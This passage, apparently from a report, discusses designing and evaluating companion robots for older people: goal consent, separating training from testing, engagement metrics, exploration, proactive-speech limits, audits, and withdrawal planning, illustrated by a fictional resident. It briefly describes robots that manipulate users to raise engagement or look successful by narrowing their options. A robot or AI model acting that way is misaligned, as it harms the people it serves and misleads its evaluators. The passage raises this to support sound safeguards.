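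ElliQ's rule that users must agree to goals caregivers suggest partly works this way. Dor Skuler, chief executive of ElliQ's maker, told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, that the rule also covers goals that clinicians recommend. Berlinger and colleagues describe an exception for health professionals, who set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions, once a user has connected ElliQ to them.

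It would be useful to know how often users refuse the goals ElliQ suggests. If nearly everyone says yes, ElliQ may be good at suggesting goals, or it may be hard to turn down. Agreeing to a goal is also different from agreeing to the methods used to reach it. A woman who wants to drink more water hasn't necessarily agreed to let the robot bring up her stomach ache to persuade her.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

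If a company trains a robot on Marta's ratings and then uses the same ratings to judge the training, the robot will pass even if it has only made her easier to please. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot that acts before people ask and saves them effort can score well on efficiency and engagement while its users lose their independence. They want researchers to measure independence, confidence and retained skills directly.

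A company can train the robot on ratings and corrections but judge it by home visits whose results never enter the training data. This separation is easy to lose, for example when managers use the visits to choose among ten versions of the software. Suppose the ten are equally good and the visits measure each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest score will, on average, look about 3 points better than it is. The company should therefore check its chosen version in a fresh group of homes.

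Engineers who follow this rule give up some of their best data. The separation also does little good if both measures are opinions, so at least part of the test should be a task such as carrying the basket upstairs.

The robot also should not be the only source of measurements. Oitzman and Demaitre report that ElliQ can use conversations, for example about a trip to the market, to score how well someone manages everyday tasks. This might catch a decline early. But the company would control both the product and the test if it used these scores to show that ElliQ keeps people independent.

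### Dropping engagement as a target

Manipulation can raise engagement, so Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot built to maximise engagement may act against its user's interests. Berlinger and colleagues argue that it is ethically unsound for a company's metrics or marketing to put time with an AI companion ahead of time with other people. They base this on ElliQ's code of ethics, which also prohibits using the relationship to sell people extra products.

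Skuler nevertheless cited frequent contact as a strength in January 2026. He told Oitzman and Demaitre that the best health providers take pride in contacting patients once a month, and added, "We do it 45 times a day." That is once every 20 minutes over a 15-hour day. Many of these contacts may be welcome, but the number alone doesn't show that they do any good.

The best argument for tracking engagement is that a robot can't help people who don't use it. A company can watch for sudden rises and falls in use without rewarding the robot or the company's managers for increasing use. It could instead reward progress towards goals that the user chose, although a robot might then learn to suggest easy ones. Dropping engagement as a target may also cost the company money. In the recommender simulations, penalising changes in people's tastes reduced engagement by nearly 30%, but there is no comparable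 figure for home robots.

### Offering what the robot has learned not to offer

The robot that matched its offers to Marta's acceptances ended up suggesting cards nine times out of ten, although she accepted 55% of card offers and 45% of music offers. Suppose that it now sets aside a fifth of its evenings, on which it offers the two equally often whatever she has accepted before. If cards make up a share *p* of this month's offers, their share next month will be

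*p*′ = 0.8 × 0.55*p* / (0.55*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)) + 0.1

The share settles at about 67%, where *p*² = 0.45. Marta then gets about ten offers of music a month instead of three, and the robot loses less than one acceptance a month. Her tastes could still change with practice, but the robot would keep offering her music, and an evaluator would have enough offers to notice if she had lost interest in it.

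Andriella and colleagues recommend this kind of exploration throughout a robot's use. Simulations offer some support, since steady random exploration slowed the narrowing of people's interests, but the approach remains a proposal for homes. They also warn that surprises can distress some people, including some autistic children, and suggest introducing new things gradually with help from carers. People should also be able to rule out options permanently, so that a robot doesn't harm someone who has given up drinking by continuing to offer them wine.

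### Asking again at intervals

A preference the robot recorded in January may be wrong by June. Andriella and colleagues suggest that robots check old inferences with the user and let some stored information fade. If someone checks with Marta every three months, a preference that changes at a random moment will stay out of date for about six weeks on average, compared with about six months if they check once a year. The company could also make some inferences expire unless she renews them, so that a missed check does less damage.

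Asking her again helps prevent *preference lock-in*, but it can't show whether the robot caused the change, and she may now be judging by a different standard (*response shift*). The interviewer should ask for her present view first, then show her the old answer and ask what has changed. A person should ask the important questions, because some people will find it awkward to tell a companion robot that they want less of it.

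### How often the robot may speak first

Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot should push its help on people in *When Should Robots Intervene?* They asked 32 volunteers, aged 31 on average, to play a nurse choosing food, drinks and pills for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom. Each person did the task twice, for five or six minutes each time. One robot followed them closely and offered help when they turned or moved. If they spoke while facing away, it might ask them to look at it. The other usually kept its distance and offered help when they turned towards it or reached a difficult part of the task.

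| | Constant robot | Selective robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 14 | 15 |
| Intrusiveness, from 1 to 5 | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| Engagement score | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| Messages from the robot | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Messages from the person | 18.3 | 21.8 |

The remaining three had no preference. The constant robot was clearly more intrusive, but engagement hardly differed between the two, so a company that tracked only engagement would have missed the problem. Some people who preferred the constant robot admitted it was intrusive but liked having company in an unfamiliar place. Those who preferred the selective one felt less pressure and more in control.

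Only 29 people expressed a preference, so the near-even split doesn't establish that people in general are evenly divided. The true share who prefer the selective robot could plausibly be anything from about a third to 70%. Participants also spent only a few minutes with the robot in a storeroom, so the study can't show how people would feel about having it in their kitchen every morning for months.

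A limit should count the exchanges that the robot starts. The two robots spoke almost equally often, so a cap on total messages would barely have distinguished them. But if each answered every remark once, the constant robot started about ten exchanges per session and the selective one about four.

Outsiders can't check whether ElliQ keeps to its daily limit, because its code gives no number. A low limit could be bad for people who are lonely and rarely start a conversation. The user should be able to raise the limit, but the robot shouldn't raise it just because she usually answers.

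### Review by someone outside the household

If a robot offers Marta only cards, it will predict very well how she spends her evenings. Andriella and colleagues explain that a system that keeps confirming its own assumptions becomes more confident and appears to be succeeding, so they recommend outside audits. In their imagined example of an exercise robot, therapists regularly inspect what the robot has inferred about each user and correct what is out of date.

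A reviewer can also help settle conflicts in advance. Andriella and colleagues mention a person with diabetes who wants to eat a lot of ice lollies. They suggest that users, medical experts and ethicists decide together what a robot should do in such cases, because a robot that keeps overruling people will seem controlling.

A code of ethics is cheaper than an audit, and it can influence a product before it is built. Skuler, the founder of ElliQ's maker, drafted the company's first ethical principles in 2016, before the product existed, and staff revised them as they ran into problems. He preferred this to an internal "ethics police" that approved every feature. But Berlinger and colleagues note that products sold directly to the public are unlikely to face an institution's AI review committee. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting its pilots, but no agency does this for a customer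 who buys one herself.

Reviewers could intrude on Marta's privacy, since she may not want her son, or a stranger, to read what she said to the robot at midnight. Reviewers could start with counts of offers, refusals and overtures, and read conversations only if something looks wrong and she agrees. She should choose the reviewer where possible, because relatives and landlords have their own interests.

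### What happens when someone takes a robot away

*Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of 20 telepresence robots in five Canadian care homes between 2021 and 2024. A telepresence robot is a screen on wheels that a relative can drive from elsewhere during a video call. The residents had dementia and didn't have to do anything to receive a call. One daughter visited by robot every day, spoke Cantonese with her mother and guided her through simple exercises. The researchers interviewed 18 residents, 17 relatives and 20 staff and managers.

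When the robots were removed, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left." She had also liked seeing people through the robot, so she may have missed them at least as much as the robot itself. Another resident had enjoyed the robot visits too, but didn't expect the removal to affect his life. He had a telephone by his bed and was used to it. Hung and colleagues report both reactions but didn't measure how common either was, so their study is more useful for identifying possible problems than for predicting how often they will occur.

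The difference between these two residents suggests checking what else a person can use before removing a robot. What relatives have stopped doing also matters. Hung and colleagues found that the robots could reduce some families' in-person visits, or their need to visit in person. If a daughter has got used to visiting by robot, her mother may get neither kind of visit once it is removed. This would be *dependence* even though the mother has lost no skill, because the people around her have changed their habits.

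Keeping the robots also made work for staff, who had to charge them, move them and make sure they were available. Some homes worried about the extra work when they were already short of people. Hung and colleagues ask whether the individual, the care home or the supplier should be responsible for keeping a useful robot going. It is best to settle this before residents come to rely on the robot.

*Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, a 2023 pilot study, examines attachment more closely. It placed a humanoid robot with 13 older people in Japan for 32 to 134 days and then took it away. The participants lived alone, were 83 on average, and mostly saw relatives about once a month. Questionnaires showed they were still closely attached to the robot after it was gone. In interviews they described distress and loneliness, but also said that the relationship had been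 meaningful and that they were content with their memories of it.

Some sadness when a robot is taken away is not a sufficient reason to refuse people one, just as sadness at the end of a holiday isn't a reason to refuse them a holiday. A care provider needs to know whether people end up lonelier than they were before the robot came. People may also describe their memories more kindly to the researchers who lent them the robot. Not everyone is sorry to see one go. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, some older people expected to miss theirs, but others were ashamed to have it at home because it suggested that they needed care.

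### Robots that stayed and robots that stopped

Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, found that families can gradually stop using a robot without getting rid of it. Twenty families in the Toronto area had a Luka in 2021. Luka is a tabletop robot that reads picture books to small children. Zhao and McEwen spoke to 19 of the families four years later, when the children were 7 to 10. Eighteen still had the robot, and the other had passed it on to a cousin. Use had fallen sharply after the first year. Some families played music on the robot or gave it to a younger child, and many kept it as a souvenir of a child learning to read.

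When his family let the battery run flat, one nine-year-old burst into tears and said, "He's dead! We killed him!" He was relieved when they plugged it in and it started again. These families could retire the robot at their own pace because it still worked. They had also bought it themselves, which may have made them more likely to keep it.

Owners of Moxie had less choice. Moxie was a small robot with large green eyes and a child's voice that Embodied sold to help children practise social skills. When the company shut down, parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, describe Embodied's response as inadequate. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown, and offered a project called OpenMoxie to keep the robots running. But OpenMoxie came at the last minute,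 required technical skill and had little support.

Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of such videos and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue. Supporters suggested basic functions that work offline, money set aside to keep the service running, and government guarantees. Opponents said that businesses fail, and that keeping the robot going could prolong an unhealthy dependence. The videos showed children at their most upset, so the survey can't show how most Moxie owners reacted, or what people who hadn't seen the distress would think.

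The opponents have a reasonable concern about dependence, but a company's bankruptcy is a poor way to end it, because every child loses the robot on the same day, whether or not they are ready.

### What to settle before delivery

The first thing to agree on is how much notice people will get before the robot is withdrawn. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that human losses often follow an illness or a gradual loss of contact, while a shutdown can come without warning. People who grieve for a machine may also get little sympathy. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on posts in five online communities about AI companions and recommends a clear ending, so that users aren't left wondering whether the companion will return. Its designs are proposals for chatbots, but a home robot could also have a last day that people know in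 advance.

A company that has run out of money can't be relied on to keep a promise of notice. If servers and support cost $10 a month per robot, the maker could place $60 with a trustee at delivery to cover six months of service. The sum should allow for the cost per robot rising as customers leave. The maker could also deposit the software needed to run basic functions offline, with instructions that an ordinary owner can follow.

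The second matter is who or what will take over each of the robot's jobs. A bedside telephone might replace a telepresence robot, but only if the resident can still use a telephone. Andriella and colleagues consider it an ethical requirement to help people rebuild their independence when a robot leaves. That is much easier if they have kept up some practice, so the agreement should list the skills the person wants to keep and say who will check them.

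Deleting the robot's data about its user protects her privacy, but a replacement robot without that data can upset her. Nagata and colleagues had to replace the robots in their Japanese study partway through. One woman was confused because her new robot looked identical but its count of days since first use had restarted. They recommend preserving such details and planning for distress if the robot has to be taken away. The user could decide in advance what should pass to a replacement, what she will keep, and what the company must delete. The company shouldn't reuse its stored model of her for somebody else because, as Andriella and colleagues warn, assumptions fitted to one person may be wrong for the next.

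Finally, someone has to pay for withdrawing the robot. A family might agree to cover the lease but not a carer's time after the robot has gone. Researchers who lend out robots should budget for withdrawal as well as delivery. Governments that pay for robots could make notice and handover a condition of payment. Washington State, for example, began paying for ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. None of the six principles in ElliQ's published code covers what happens when the service ends.

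### A year with a companion in a sheltered flat

Joan, a fictional example, is 82 and lives in her own flat in a block for older people that has an on-site manager. The housing association leases her a talking companion robot for 12 months. She wants it to greet her in the morning, remind her to take her tablets and suggest people to ring. She lets it start up to six conversations a day, not counting the tablet reminders.

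A visitor who has no connection with the robot's maker does the measuring, and the company tells the visitor about every software update. The plan runs as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| The month before delivery | The visitor records Joan's routines, skills and wishes, and all parties sign the withdrawal agreement |
| Month 1 | The visitor checks the settings but doesn't count her opinion of the robot, which is still new |
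| Month 3 | The visitor repeats the measurements and asks again about her goals and the daily limit |
| Month 6 | The same checks, followed by a week without the robot |
| Month 9 | The same checks, and a second test of anything that went wrong in the trial week |
| Month 12 | The same checks, and a decision to keep, limit or return the robot |

The visitor and the manager also agree on what will trigger a review. A review is a conversation with Joan to find out what has happened, and it doesn't automatically lead to removing the robot.

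| Measure | Before the robot | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Doses missed per week, out of 14 | 1 | 3 or more |
| Times per week she sees or rings someone | 8 | An average below 6 over four weeks |
| Loneliness, from 20 to 80 | 42 | A rise of 6 points or more between visits |
| Ringing her daughter and filling her pill box unaided | Can do both | Can no longer do one of them |
| Conversations the robot starts that she ignores or cuts short | None yet | More than half over two weeks |
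| Offers of each activity on her original list | None yet | Fewer than four in a month, unless she has struck it off |

These thresholds are judgements, but we can estimate how often some would cause false alarms. Joan missed 4 of 56 doses in the month before delivery, or about one a week. If nothing has changed, she would still miss three or more in a given week about 7% of the time. If she has got worse and now misses four a week on average, a threshold of three would detect the change in a given week about 81% of the time. A threshold of four would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

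The loneliness threshold is rougher. Nagata and colleagues measured loneliness in five women four times each after the robot arrived, which gives 15 intervals between visits. Loneliness rose by 6 points or more in two of those intervals, possibly for reasons unrelated to the robot. In some reviews, Joan's visitor should expect to find another cause, such as an illness or a quarrel with a neighbour.

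The robot goes if she asks, even if every score has improved. Her wish to stop is separate from the list of triggers.

### The week without the robot

Joan agrees to the trial week before delivery, and the visitor asks her again just before it starts. Joan or the manager can end it at any time. The robot spends the week in the manager's office, so that Joan isn't looking at a silent machine. The manager checks Joan's pill box every evening. If a late dose of any medicine would be dangerous, someone reminds her to take it on time, and the visitor leaves that medicine out of the count.

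A week is shorter than the two weeks suggested for a laundry robot, because nobody can save up a morning greeting or a tablet for later. It is still too short to show whether she would drift away from friends whom she rings once a month. In this invented case, the results are:

| | Average week before the robot | Last week with it | Week without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses missed, out of 14 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
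| Times she saw or rang someone | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Days she was dressed by nine | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Joan says the mornings were too quiet and she wants the robot back. On its own, this is a good reason to return it, since she kept up her friendships and her mornings without it. But her missed tablets are probably more than bad luck, because at her old rate she would miss four or more in a week less than 2% of the time.

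The robot may have weakened Joan's habit of checking the box, or her memory may have declined anyway. The manager doesn't have to find out which, because in either case Joan now needs a reminder that will still work if the company fails.

She gets a pill box with its own alarm, and the robot mentions the tablets only if the box is still shut half an hour later. In month 9, she spends another week without the robot but with the new box and misses one dose, so the visitor knows that the backup works, at least for now.

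If Joan decides in month 12 to return the robot, the manager sets a date four weeks away. The robot starts three conversations a day in the second week and only says good morning in the third and fourth. Meanwhile, a neighbour who also gets up early begins to ring her at half past eight. Nobody has tested whether tapering like this makes the loss easier, so the visitor comes back a month later to ask Joan how she is and to count her tablets.
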